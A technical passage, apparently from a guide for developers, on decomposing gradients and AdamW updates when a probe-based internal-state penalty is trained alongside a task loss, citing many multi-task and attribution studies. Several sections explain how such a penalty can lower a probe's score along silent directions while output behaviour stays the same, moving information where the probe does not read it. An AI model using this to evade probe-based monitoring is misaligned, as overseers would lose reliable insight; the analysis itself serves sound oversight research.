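The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so these products are correct on average. If each half's squared norm is around 100 and the product across halves is around 10, then about nine-tenths of each half's squared norm is noise. A single product is noisy and can give a negative estimate of a squared norm, so it is best to average the products over many logged steps before computing a cosine. The split often needs no extra computation, because training on large batches already computes gradients in smaller pieces before adding them up.

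### Auxiliary losses

These measures come from work on auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives meant to improve a main task. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the auxiliary gradient only while its cosine with the main gradient isn't negative. The paper's example uses a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards and the cosine is 1, but at θ = 5 they push in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. The same auxiliary loss can therefore help early in training and hurt later, so these measures are worth logging throughout a run.

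A version of the rule that scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine provably converges on the main loss if the steps are small enough, but the proof doesn't show that it converges faster. In a test on image classifiers, the main task was to recognise one class of image and the auxiliary task another. The cosine was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, for which it was mostly negative.

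Noise still caused problems. With dissimilar classes, the rule didn't begin to block the harmful task until around step 15,000. In a simple navigation game where a perfect teacher provided the auxiliary loss, the rule did worse than adding the two gradients, because noise made the teacher's helpful gradients appear to conflict with the main task's. For Atari games, Du and colleagues smoothed the cosine with a moving average that gave each new value a weight of 0.001. This suppresses spikes, but the average reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so it reacts slowly to real changes.

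They also argue that high dimensions are not a problem for gradients that truly point the same way, because the noise cancels, but it cancels only in the inner product, not in the norms. In their simulation of two noisy copies of one vector, the cosine should settle at ½ if the noise is as large as the signal, however many dimensions there are.

A high cosine isn't necessarily good either. Du and colleagues point out that an auxiliary gradient with a cosine of exactly 1 only raises the learning rate. For an internal-state penalty, this would mean that the task loss alone was already pushing the weights in the penalty's direction.

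A single cosine averages over all the examples in a batch. Dery, Dauphin and Grangier (2021), in *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition*, instead compute the main task's gradient for each example separately. Any part of the auxiliary gradient that is perpendicular to all of these gradients is neutral, since a small step along it changes no example's main-task loss to first order. They split the rest into components along perpendicular directions and call each component helpful if its sign matches that of the main gradient's component in that direction, and harmful if it is opposite.

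Suppose the task gradient (3, 0) in the earlier example is the average of two examples' gradients, (3, 2) and (3, −2). A step on the penalty alone moves the weights by η·(1, −2). This lowers the first example's loss by η and raises the second's by 7η, for an average rise of 3η. The cosine of −0.45 doesn't show that one example's loss falls while the other's rises. If both examples instead had the gradient (3, 0), the penalty gradient would split into a harmful part, (−1, 0), and a neutral part, (0, 2). A step along the neutral part would achieve 4η of the 5η reduction in the penalty without changing the task loss to first order. The neutral part can include silent directions, but a neutral direction may still change the model's outputs on other text.

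The split into helpful and harmful parts depends on the choice of directions. With the two examples (3, 2) and (3, −2) and the original axes, the penalty gradient has a harmful part of (−1, 0) and no part that actually helps the task, because the task gradient is zero along the second axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees splits the same gradient into a helpful part of (0.5, 0.5) and a harmful part of (−1.5, 1.5). The net effect on the task is −3 in both cases. Anyone reporting the size of the harmful part therefore has to specify the directions used.

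Dery and colleagues use the main directions of variation among the per-example gradients, typically 5 to 20 directions from 32 or 64 examples, and recompute them every few steps. In a test with only 50 training images each of cats and dogs, their method reached 67.1% accuracy, against 65.3% for ordinary joint training. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. The best setting used only the neutral part of the auxiliary gradient and a small amount of the main gradient. Evidently, a gradient component can affect the result even if it does not immediately raise the main task's loss.

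### Whether conflict predicts performance

There is only weak evidence that conflicting gradients cause worse models, though much of this literature assumed it. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) compared single-task and multi-task models on image and text benchmarks, varying the set of auxiliary tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation, but it had little or no correlation with performance on new data and did not predict which auxiliary tasks would help. The differences in performance on new data appeared within a few epochs, when the training loss was still far above its final value, so it makes sense to log more often at the start of a run.

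Royer and colleagues found that conflicts arise naturally in joint training and vary with the layer and learning rate, but barely change with model size or the loss weights. If that also holds for internal-state penalties, lowering λ would reduce the penalty's effect on the model's parameters without making conflicts much rarer.

*ForkMerge* (2023) found that a conflicting auxiliary gradient could reduce overfitting, which is one reason why conflict can be harmless. The paper compared the cosine between the task and auxiliary gradients with the change in performance after a single step, taken from a half-trained model with the auxiliary loss included. Replacing the auxiliary task with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, gave a similar pattern. An L2 penalty often opposes the task gradient, and developers use it because the resulting model tends to do better on new data.

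There are also positive results, such as the correlation of 0.94 in the molecule experiment, although that concerns how tasks relate to each other and not how well the final model performs. Dey and Ning (2024), in *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Auxiliary Learning and Task-Specific Adaptation*, trained molecule models with five auxiliary tasks at equal weights, and then kept only the three that looked most promising from their gradients. This improved results on seven of eight datasets, but on five of the eight, the result was still worse than training with no auxiliary tasks. They didn't compare this with dropping two tasks at random, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer tasks.

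All of these studies test whether an extra loss helps the main task. Developers who add an internal-state penalty usually accept somewhat worse task performance in return for a change in behaviour, and none of the studies measured that trade-off. The cosine and norm ratio still accurately describe what each term contributed to a step's gradient, but there is little basis for using them to predict the trained model's performance or behaviour.

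### Conflict in a video model

The auxiliary loss in *AcrossVAM2.0* (Wu and Hong, 2026) resembles an internal-state penalty in that it is computed from activations in the middle of the model. Wu and Hong adapted a text-to-video model with 5 billion weights by training about 12.6 million new ones, mostly in low-rank adapters. The main loss trains the model to generate video. For the auxiliary loss, a small network takes the activations at block 15 as input and predicts how points on visible surfaces move. Unlike a frozen probe, this network is trained along with the model.

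They ran 1,000 steps with each of three random seeds. Whenever the two gradients conflicted, they removed the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposed the main one, a technique called PCGrad. Before this correction, the gradients over the last 100 steps looked like this:

| Seed | Mean cosine | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0016 | 41.25% |
| Second | −0.0039 | 57.5% |
| Third | −0.0031 | 52.5% |

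Wu and Hong conclude that conflict is frequent and that a mean cosine near zero can hide it, because positive and negative values cancel. They take this as support for correcting conflicts step by step instead of choosing a smaller weight for the auxiliary loss.

They are right that a mean can hide conflict, but their numbers don't show that it did here. Unrelated gradients also have a mean cosine near zero, and they conflict half the time. Over 100 independent steps, chance alone would usually give a conflict rate between 40% and 60%. All three seeds fall in that range, and their average is 50.4%.

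The sample size is uncertain, since 41.25% of 100 steps isn't a whole number. According to the paper's algorithm, the correction runs separately on two small batches on each of eight processors, so 100 steps may contain 1,600 comparisons. If those were all independent, chance would keep the rate within about 2.5 points of 50%, and the first two seeds would differ from 50% by far more. But the first seed would show less conflict than chance and the second would show more, so even on this reading there is no consistent tendency to conflict.

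The auxiliary loss has no gradient in the blocks after block 15, so the cosines are closer to zero if the measurement includes adapters in those blocks. Including them doesn't change the cosines' signs, so it can't explain the conflict rates.

A more direct test compared the full method with an otherwise identical version without the correction. Relative to a control without the auxiliary loss, the uncorrected version reduced point-tracking error by 0.0085 on average and the corrected one by 0.0071. Sharpness improved in all three seeds with the correction and in two of three without it. With so few seeds, these results are weak evidence about whether correcting conflicts helped.

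### Dividing the update in a physics model

The second study found stronger conflict and measured how much of each term's progress remained. *Lantern* (Ahmad, Venkataswamy and Fox, 2026) trained a diffusion model to imitate a simulator of particle showers, the cascades that form when a high-energy particle hits a detector. The main loss trains the model to remove noise from examples. An auxiliary loss compares the energy in each detector cell with the true value, giving more weight to low-energy cells.

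The paper tests five rules for combining the two gradients. PCGrad, as implemented here, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. GradNorm learns a weight for each loss to balance their gradient norms. ConFIG and IMTL-G choose a direction at equal angles to the two gradients but differ in step length. Lantern uses the paper's own rule, which takes the step length from the denoising gradient and lets the auxiliary gradient influence only the direction, with less influence when the conflict is severe.

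The "progress kept" columns use the same measure as the two-weight example, where the task kept 0.67 of its progress and the penalty kept 0.40. Sample error is a distance between generated and simulated showers, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. Training on the denoising loss alone gave an error of 30.9.

| Rule | Angle between gradients | Denoising progress kept | Auxiliary progress kept | Cosine of step with denoising gradient | Cosine of step with auxiliary gradient | Sample error |
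|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 120° | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 32.8 |
| GradNorm | 128° | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 60.3 |
| PCGrad | 124° | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 68.5 |
| ConFIG | 92° | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 204.7 |
| IMTL-G | 117° | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 406.9 |

The figures are averages over three seeds and apply to the combined gradient before the optimiser rescales it. An angle of 120° corresponds to a cosine of −0.5, which is far from the video model's near-zero cosines.

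No column predicts sample quality well. ConFIG had the least conflict and made the most denoising progress per step, yet its samples were the second worst. Ahmad and colleagues warn that these ratios must be read alongside the quality measures. The ratio of denoising progress to auxiliary progress is a somewhat better predictor, and orders four of the rules correctly. The exception is GradNorm, which had the second-best samples even though it was the only rule that favoured the auxiliary loss.

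Lantern's entry in the table is also puzzling. Progress kept equals the cosine multiplied by the relative length of the step, so Lantern's two figures of 0.71 imply a step about as long as the denoising gradient. At 120°, however, the rule's published formula should shorten the step to about half that length. The published numbers are medians of per-epoch statistics, which don't have to obey the formula exactly, but the gap is large.

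Their handling of extreme values is worth copying. Ratios become very large when the auxiliary gradient is close to zero, so they used only epochs in which the auxiliary loss was active, dropped those in which its gradient norm was less than a quarter of the median, and reported the share they dropped (8% to 13%, depending on the rule).

The timing of the auxiliary loss mattered at least as much as the rule. In every run in the table, the auxiliary loss faded out by epoch 650 of 800. When they kept it on to the end under Lantern's own rule, the sample error rose from 32.8 to between 173 and 236. They report that the auxiliary gradient aligned with the denoising gradient early in training and opposed it later. An average over the whole run would obscure this change.

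They repeated the comparison with a second auxiliary loss, based on differences between neighbouring cells. They say its gradient stayed aligned with denoising throughout training, and under Lantern it did no harm on any schedule. But under the other four rules it did more damage than the conflicting loss, with sample errors from 134 to over 3,000. They attribute this to noisier gradients.

Internal-state penalties are usually combined with the task loss in a plain weighted sum, and Ahmad and colleagues tried that too. They gave the first auxiliary loss a weight of 0.0001 for the whole run, and the sample error reached 2,854. They report no gradient measurements for that run, so the size of the weighted auxiliary gradient is unclear. Even a weight of 0.0001 makes that gradient small only if the unweighted gradient isn't thousands of times larger than the main loss's gradient.

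## From gradients to the applied update

The logged gradients show how each term would move the weights under plain gradient descent, but almost nobody trains a language model that way. Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that averages the gradient over recent steps, rescales it separately for every weight, and shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Training code usually also clips very large gradients before passing them to the optimiser. As a result, the term with the larger gradient doesn't always move the weights further.

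A step of AdamW with clipping works as follows. Here g is the total gradient, θ is the list of weights, and squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately.

1. If g is longer than a chosen limit, scale it down to that length.
2. Update the momentum: m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g.
3. Update the average squared gradient, or second moment: v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g².
4. Both averages start at zero, so at step t divide them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get the corrected values m̂ and v̂.
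5. Change the weights by −η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − η·γ·θ.

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero, and γ sets the strength of weight decay.

### Momentum

Momentum is a weighted average of gradients, so it splits the same way the gradient does. A script can keep two averages, m_task and m_pen, and update each with its own term's gradient. The two add up to m at every step. This only requires memory for one or two extra numbers per trainable weight.

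Momentum spreads each gradient's effect over later steps. With β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of m, and nearly half of a gradient's total contribution comes seven or more steps after the script computed it. The penalty therefore keeps moving the weights for a while after a schedule switches it off.

Averaging also shrinks noise more than signal. A gradient that points in an unrelated random direction at each step shrinks to about 23% of its length in m, while a constant gradient keeps its full length. If the task gradient is pure noise of length 10 and the penalty gradient is constant with length 1, the ratio of task to penalty falls from 10 to about 2.3 before any rescaling.

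### Adam's rescaling

The second moment doesn't split, because the square of a sum contains a cross term:

(g_task + g_pen)² = g_task² + 2·g_task·g_pen + g_pen²

Both terms affect v, and v then sets the step size for both.

Suppose a model has two weights, a task gradient of (3, 0) and a penalty gradient of (0, 0.001). The task gradient is 3,000 times as long. At Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so each weight moves by η·g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly η for both. The penalty therefore moves its weight about as far as the task moves the other, though someone looking only at gradient norms could conclude that the penalty did nothing.

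The penalty weight λ therefore has less influence than it appears to. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows this in a toy model with two tasks, where some weights serve only one task. Multiplying one task's loss by 10 made the first update to that task's own weights ten times larger under plain gradient descent, but left it unchanged under Adam. For shared weights, the scale of each loss still matters, because the larger gradient dominates both of Adam's m and v.

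This is awkward for internal-state penalties, because the weights that the task doesn't use are where a penalty can change activations without changing outputs. In the toy model with h₁ and h₂, the task gradient on the weight a was exactly zero. Under plain gradient descent, this weight falls 1,000 times more slowly if λ is cut by a factor of 1,000. Under Adam with η = 0.001, it goes from 1 to 0 in about 1,000 steps with either value of λ. Real models are less extreme, since most weights get at least some noise from the task gradient, which keeps v from becoming tiny.

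Rescaling can also create conflict between gradients that had none. Suppose the task gradient is (1, 1) and the penalty gradient is (−1, 1). Their inner product is zero, so under plain gradient descent a small step on the penalty would leave the task loss unchanged. But if past gradients on the second weight were ten times as large as on the first, Adam might multiply the two entries by 1 and 0.1. The penalty's step is then η·(1, −0.1), and it raises the task loss by

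(1, 1) · η·(1, −0.1) = 0.9η

The task's own step lowers the task loss by 1.1η, so the penalty cancels about four-fifths of that reduction, even though the cosine between the two gradients is zero.

*UP-MOPD* (2026), which trains one model to imitate several specialised teachers, proves a related result. Even when a combined gradient would reduce every teacher's loss, the rescaled step can increase one of those losses. The proof shows only that such cases exist. The paper recommends checking the step the optimiser is about to take.

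*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that can quantify this effect. The paper removes from one gradient every component along a set of protected directions, applies AdamW's rescaling, and calculates what fraction of the result's length then lies in those directions. In the two-weight example, with the task gradient as the protected direction, this fraction rises from 0 to 0.63.

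The second moment also retains the effect of a large gradient for many steps. *AdamO* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, a brief spike in an extra loss's gradient can suppress the main task's steps long after the spike has passed. Suppose the task gradient on some weight is always 1, and the penalty adds a gradient of 100 for one step. With β₂ = 0.999 and no clipping, v jumps from 1 to about 11.2, which cuts the task's steps to 30% of their former size. A thousand steps later they are still at 46%, although the spike disappeared from the momentum within the first hundred.

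Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. It replaces the momentum matrix with one that has the same directions, all at equal strength. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows that this shrinks the contributions of strong tasks and amplifies those of weak ones, and warns that it may amplify noise too. A small penalty gradient can therefore make up a large share of the update under Muon as well.

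### Clipping and weight decay

Clipping scales down the sum of the task and penalty gradients when its length exceeds a limit, so a penalty can shrink the task's contribution even when the two gradients don't conflict. Suppose the task gradient has length 1, the penalty gradient has length 3, and they are perpendicular. Their sum has length √10, or about 3.16. If the limit is 1, clipping multiplies both gradients by about 0.32, which shortens the task gradient by about two-thirds. Without the penalty, the task gradient would have been within the limit and kept its full length.

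To split a clipped gradient into its task and penalty parts, a script should multiply both parts by the factor that scaled the total gradient, as with GRPO's limit. If the training code instead clips each entry of the gradient separately, the script should use a separate factor for each weight, equal to the clipped entry divided by the original. Under Adam, a clipping factor cancels out if it stays constant from step to step, because it scales m̂ and √v̂ equally, but not if it is small only on steps when the penalty spikes.

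Weight decay belongs to neither the task loss nor the penalty, so it needs a separate entry in any account of the update. It adds −η·γ·θ to the weights, which moves them towards zero, and it can lower a probe's score on its own if smaller weights produce smaller activations. With LoRA adapters, it pulls the model back towards its original state and so partly undoes the effects of both terms. Older code adds the decay to the loss, so its gradient passes through m and v like any other term's.

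### Two conventions for a term's share

Since v doesn't split, the size of a term's share under Adam depends on a convention. One is to keep the rescaling that the optimiser actually used and apply it to each term's momentum:

u_task = −η·m̂_task/(√v̂ + ε)

u_pen = −η·m̂_pen/(√v̂ + ε)

Together with the weight decay, these parts add up exactly to the applied update. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses this split on small language models, with separate momentum for three parts of the next-token gradient and a single v computed in the normal way. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds the optimiser's state fixed for the same reason when dividing credit among training examples. The split also works for Muon, whose update is the total momentum multiplied by a matrix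 computed from that momentum.

The alternative is to remove a term, recompute m and v without it, and see how the step changes. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for single training examples in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, following the change through both of AdamW's averages.

At Adam's first step, the two conventions can differ as much as possible. The table shows a single weight, with the step and the shares in multiples of η:

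| Task gradient | Penalty gradient | Step | Task share, fixed rescaling | Penalty share, fixed rescaling | Penalty's effect by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.43 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | +1 | −3 | +4 | +2 |
| 0 | 0.001 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the top row, the penalty contributes more than half of the step, but without it the weight would have moved just as far. The same thing happened with the shared denominator of a normalised reward. Fixed rescaling shows what the applied step consisted of, while removal shows what the optimiser would have done without one of the terms. Only the shares from fixed rescaling are sure to add up to the whole step, so they are the right ones for dividing it between the task loss and the penalty. However, unlike removal, they don't count the penalty's effect in slowing the task's steps after a spike.

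Anyone who removes the penalty's gradient should specify whether they removed it from only the current step or from every step so far. Removing it from only the current step leaves its earlier gradients in AdamW's running averages, m and v. To remove it from every step so far, a script can keep a second copy of these averages along the same training path and update it with only the task gradient, clipped by its own norm. The task gradients still come from a model that the penalty has already changed.

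*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) shows that deleting directions from the gradient can affect training differently from deleting them from the optimiser's update. Xu trained small transformers on modular addition and, in some runs, deleted three directions from the training of the attention weights. When Xu deleted them from AdamW's finished update, the model reached 98% test accuracy in 2,758 steps on average, against 3,342 without the deletion. When Xu deleted them from the gradient before AdamW processed it, the model took 3,300 steps, against 3,358 without the deletion. The apparent speed-up in the first version came from AdamW's running averages, which still contained the deleted signal.

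Xu argues for studying gradients instead of updates, but Xu's aim was to find the directions that matter to a network's features. In a model trained on four operations at once, directions taken from the updates affected those features no more than random directions did, while directions from each operation's own gradient had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. A gradient is the better guide to what a loss is sensitive to, but explaining what moved the weights requires the applied update.

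The fixed-rescaling shares can also be compared weight by weight. *AdaTask* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) keeps a running average of each task's squared updates to each weight and divides it by the total over all tasks. The paper tests this ratio on a toy network with two tasks, A and B, where most of B's coefficients were about ten times as large as A's. With equal loss weights, B accounted for more than 80% of the total on almost every shared weight. Adding random noise to the 1% of weights that B dominated most raised B's error by 175% and A's by only 3%, so the ratio identified weights that mattered mainly to B.

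One remedy is to give each task its own m and v. The tasks then no longer affect each other's step sizes, but this changes the training. If λ multiplies the loss, it also has almost no effect, because each term's own v cancels it. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out this cancellation and scales each task's learning rate instead.

All these calculations are easier during training than afterwards. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, needs the optimiser's averages from the step when the model trained on an example. An ordinary checkpoint may contain m and v, but not m_task and m_pen.

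### An auxiliary loss on an unobserved quantity

Few experiments show how much this matters in practice. One of the closest is a hydrology experiment in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026). Its model combines neural networks with the physics of the water and carbon cycles and predicts, among other things, how much water evaporates from land. Satellites and other instruments constrain the total but not the fraction that passes through plants, called the transpiration fraction. Two models can therefore fit the observations equally well but give different transpiration fractions.

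To find out how much such models could differ, the researchers trained ten copies together with an auxiliary loss that pushed each copy's average transpiration away from its nearest neighbours'. Like an internal-state penalty, this loss acts on a quantity inside the model that the main loss doesn't directly determine. It must not make the fit worse, because disagreement between badly fitting models would be weak evidence about the data.

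The usual precaution is to make the auxiliary gradient perpendicular to the main one. Under AdamW this fails for two reasons. The optimiser rescales the auxiliary gradient after the projection, which can bring back a component along the main gradient, as it did with (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The auxiliary gradient also enters m and v, where it changes the main loss's later steps. The paper's method, NANO, therefore does the projection inside the optimiser:

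1. Update m and v with the main gradient alone, and compute the main step u = m̂/√v̂.
2. Divide the current auxiliary gradient by √v̂ plus a floor, which is normally 0.1 times the median √v̂ in the same block of weights.
3. Remove the components of the result that lie along the main gradient and along m̂.
4. Shrink what remains if it is longer than u. Call it a, and shrink it again if the sum of √v̂·a² over all weights exceeds the sum of √v̂·u².
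5. Change the weights by −η·(u + a), and apply weight decay as usual.

In the two-weight example, ignoring the floor, the rescaled penalty direction is (−1, 0.1). Removing its component along the task gradient (1, 1) gives (−0.55, 0.55), which leaves the task loss unchanged to first order. Dividing by √v̂ concentrates the auxiliary step in weights where the main gradient is usually small, and the floor limits how much the division can amplify the step there. If √v̂ is a fair substitute for the true curvature, the shrinking limits the combined step's curvature effect to twice that of the main step.

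The comparison included ordinary training from different random seeds without the auxiliary loss, and two methods that project the gradient before AdamW processes it. One was a version of PCGrad that changes only the auxiliary gradient. The other was Bloop, which Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues introduced in *Careful with that Scalpel* (2024). They noticed that projecting against a batch's main gradient removes almost nothing on average when noise dominates that gradient, so Bloop uses a moving average of past main gradients instead. The table gives means and standard deviations over three repetitions of the ten-copy experiment.

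| Method | Median test loss | Worst copy's test loss | Standard deviation of transpiration fraction | Spread of transpiration fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 1.919 ± 0.017 | 2.130 ± 0.010 | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| PCGrad | 1.887 ± 0.025 | 2.163 ± 0.026 | 0.177 ± 0.007 | 0.621 ± 0.009 |
| Bloop | 2.135 ± 0.064 | 2.429 ± 0.152 | 0.103 ± 0.015 | 0.340 ± 0.044 |
| NANO | 1.876 ± 0.016 | 2.034 ± 0.076 | 0.143 ± 0.026 | 0.491 ± 0.093 |

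With NANO, the spread in the transpiration fraction between copies rose from 0.031 to 0.491, and every copy fitted better than the worst one trained without the auxiliary loss. Total evaporation varied about as much between copies as before. This is strong evidence that an auxiliary loss can greatly change an internal quantity while the outputs look the same, at least in a model where the data do not determine that quantity.

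The evidence that the optimiser-level correction was necessary is weaker. PCGrad ignores AdamW's rescaling, yet it produced the largest spread and a median fit about as good as NANO's. Its worst copy was only 0.033 worse than the worst copy without the auxiliary loss, not much more than the variation between repetitions. Bloop did clearly worse, but Gikalo and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the auxiliary loss for each method. They also didn't test NANO's components separately, so it is unclear which helped.

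They list other limits. The guarantees hold for one step at a time, so small errors in the main loss can build up. √v̂ measures the size of past gradients, not curvature. The method needs an extra backward pass per step, which raised training time from about 9 hours to 12. They tested only one model and one internal quantity, but they expect the method to transfer because it uses only the two gradients and AdamW's averages.

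NANO may not suit a developer who wants a language model to behave better, even if it transfers to such models. It directs the auxiliary loss towards weights that the main loss leaves unchanged, where a penalty could plausibly change a probe's output without changing what the model writes.

### A running account of both losses

With a share of the update for each term, it is possible to estimate how much each term changed each loss. At every step, take the inner product of each term's share with the gradient of each loss, then add up the results over training:

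C(k, j) = Σₜ u_k(t) · ∇L_j(θₜ)

Here k is the term that produced the share and j is the loss that changed. A negative entry means that the term lowered the loss. For one step with the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), rescaled by (1, 0.1), the account in multiples of η is:

| | Change in task loss | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task's share of the update | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Penalty's share of the update | +0.9 | −1.1 |
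| Both together | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both losses fall slightly, which on a training curve would look like slow progress with no conflict between the two terms. The breakdown by term shows two large, opposing effects that mostly cancel. In another run, the task's share of the update might account for most of the fall in the penalty, which would mean the penalty term contributed little to it directly. Weight decay also changes the weights, so it needs a third row.

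It is best to leave λ out of the penalty column, so that its entries are in the units of the probe's score. This also provides a check on the code at the first step. If the script uses the training batch for everything and no clipping occurs, the penalty's effect on the task loss should equal λ times the task's effect on the penalty. The equality need not hold at later steps, because each term's momentum then differs from its current gradient.

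The account adapts loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced in *LCA* (2019) to divide the fall in a network's loss among its individual weights. They multiplied each weight's movement by its entry in the loss gradient and called the weight helpful if the product was negative. In small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped on an average step. In one network, the first and last layers increased the loss over training as a whole. The last layer improved when they reduced its momentum, which suggests that it had been reacting to outdated gradients. A penalty's share of the update could likewise raise the penalty for a time if its momentum carried the weights too far.

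Lan and colleagues used gradients over the entire training set. A gradient from the current training batch would exaggerate progress, because the update contains the same noise. For a large model, a fixed set of evaluation texts is a practical substitute for the full training set. In reinforcement learning, measurements on fixed texts capture changes in the activations but miss changes in which responses the model writes.

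### The residual

The entries in each column should add up to the actual change in that loss, but they usually don't, because a gradient is exact only for an infinitely small step. For example, suppose the loss is ½θ² and the update moves θ by −1.5 from θ = 1, where the gradient is 1. Multiplying the gradient by the step predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5, but the step overshoots the minimum and the loss falls by only 0.375.

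Such errors accumulate. Lan and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and optimiser, and the simple sum overstated the fall in the loss in all of them, by between 75% and about 4,250%. In the four runs with Adam, the range was 75% to about 970%. They corrected this by replacing the gradient at the start of each step with a weighted average along the step:

(gradient at the start + 4 × gradient at the midpoint + gradient at the end)/6

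This is Simpson's rule for estimating an integral. For the loss ½θ², it gives an average gradient of 0.25 and a predicted change of −0.375, which is exactly right. Steps whose error was still too large were divided into smaller pieces, after which all nine totals came within 0.3% of the true change.

Part of the residual depends on both terms, because the movement from the penalty changes the slope that applies to the movement from the task loss within the same step. If the curvature is constant, the averaged gradient splits this part equally between the two terms. Other splits would match the total equally well.

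A check of the account goes like this:

1. Compare the sum of the shares, including weight decay, with the actual change in the weights. A mismatch points to a mistake in clipping or momentum, or to rounding. If the code stores the weights only at 16-bit precision, very small updates can vanish.
2. Measure both losses on the evaluation texts at the start and end of each interval, with dropout switched off.
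3. Subtract each column's total from the measured change in that loss.
4. If the difference is large compared with the entries that matter, add midpoints or shorten the intervals.

The size of the error in each interval matters as well as the total, because positive and negative errors can cancel over a run.

Computing all these gradients at every step takes too much compute for a large model. A script can instead add up each term's shares over, say, 50 steps and multiply the sums by a gradient averaged between the checkpoints before and after those steps. The total change in a loss is the same along any path between two points, as Lan and colleagues note, so the column totals can still be checked. However, the split between the terms may differ from the split along training's actual path.

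Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extended loss change allocation to language models, with measurements every 20 or 200 steps. Their method, POLCA, divides each token's loss change among arbitrary directions in weight space instead of single weights, and estimates the effect of curvature. They used it to find groups of tokens that improved together along one direction in a model trained to add three-digit numbers. In the purest group, 97% of the tokens involved carrying a digit, compared with 51% in the purest group based on the ordinary loss.

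The choice of directions mattered less than one might expect, since random directions produced a group with 90%. Separation by example is useful for a penalty because a fall in the penalty could come mainly from toxic texts or from all texts alike, and the totals can't distinguish these cases.

Kangaslahti and colleagues report that the curvature correction made almost no difference, which seems to contradict the large errors Lan and colleagues reported. They give a cosine similarity of about 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the corrected and uncorrected versions, which supports their claim only if the labels "cosine similarity" and "distance" were swapped. A small correction is plausible because their learning rate of 0.00001 was far below those in the earlier study, but the correction may not be small in other runs.

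The columns can also be parts of a gradient instead of separate losses. Rofin and colleagues used the same kind of sum to trace how a probe's direction came to carry a feature. For each part of the gradient, they measured how far its share of the update moved the activations along that direction towards their final values. In a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, the gradient from predicting the next move had no detectable effect on how the model represented squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. Parts of the gradient connected with other positions in the game shaped those representations instead, as the researchers' theory predicted.

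They had to train the model twice because they fitted the probes to the finished model and then needed the directions at every earlier step. If the probe is frozen in the penalty, or is a held-out probe fitted before training, its direction is available from the start, so one run is enough.

### Indirect effects

Even an attribution that leaves no residual assigns each weight change to the term whose gradient produced it, and that gradient may exist only because of the other term's earlier effect on the weights. Suppose a model's answer depends on the sum of two weights, x and y, and the task loss is ½(x + y − 1)². The penalty is x, weighted by λ = 0.2, and training starts at x = 1 and y = 0 under plain gradient descent. The task loss is already zero, so neither weight would move without the penalty.

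The penalty lowers x, so the sum drops below 1 and the task gradient starts to push both weights up. The sum soon settles at 0.9, after which x falls and y rises by 0.1η per step. All of y's movement comes from the task's share of the update, but y would not have moved without the penalty. If the probe reads x but not y, the task gradient is helping to move the information to where the probe doesn't read it.

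*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) examines the same mechanism between batches of data. A step on batch A changes the next gradient on batch B by roughly −η·H_B·g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of batch B's loss. LeDoux estimates that about 85% of the cumulative gradient norm in each pass through the data depended on the order of the examples. This estimate comes from a single arithmetic task and includes noise that later cancels. It is therefore weak evidence of the effect's size in language models, but still a reason not to assume that indirect effects are small.

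These effects can be followed forward through training, but with decreasing accuracy. Deng and colleagues predicted how removing one example from one training step would change the final model, then compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the rank correlation was 0.73 when they followed AdamW's real updates and 0.37 when they assumed plain gradient descent. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the AdamW correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as the learning rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The error also grew with the number of remaining steps. A penalty acts on every step, so its full indirect effect is much harder to predict this way than to measure by retraining without it.

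## Splitting the penalty's gradient by its effect on outputs

The penalty's share of an update may partly change the text the model writes and partly move the weights along silent directions, which don't affect the text. A developer can estimate the two parts separately.

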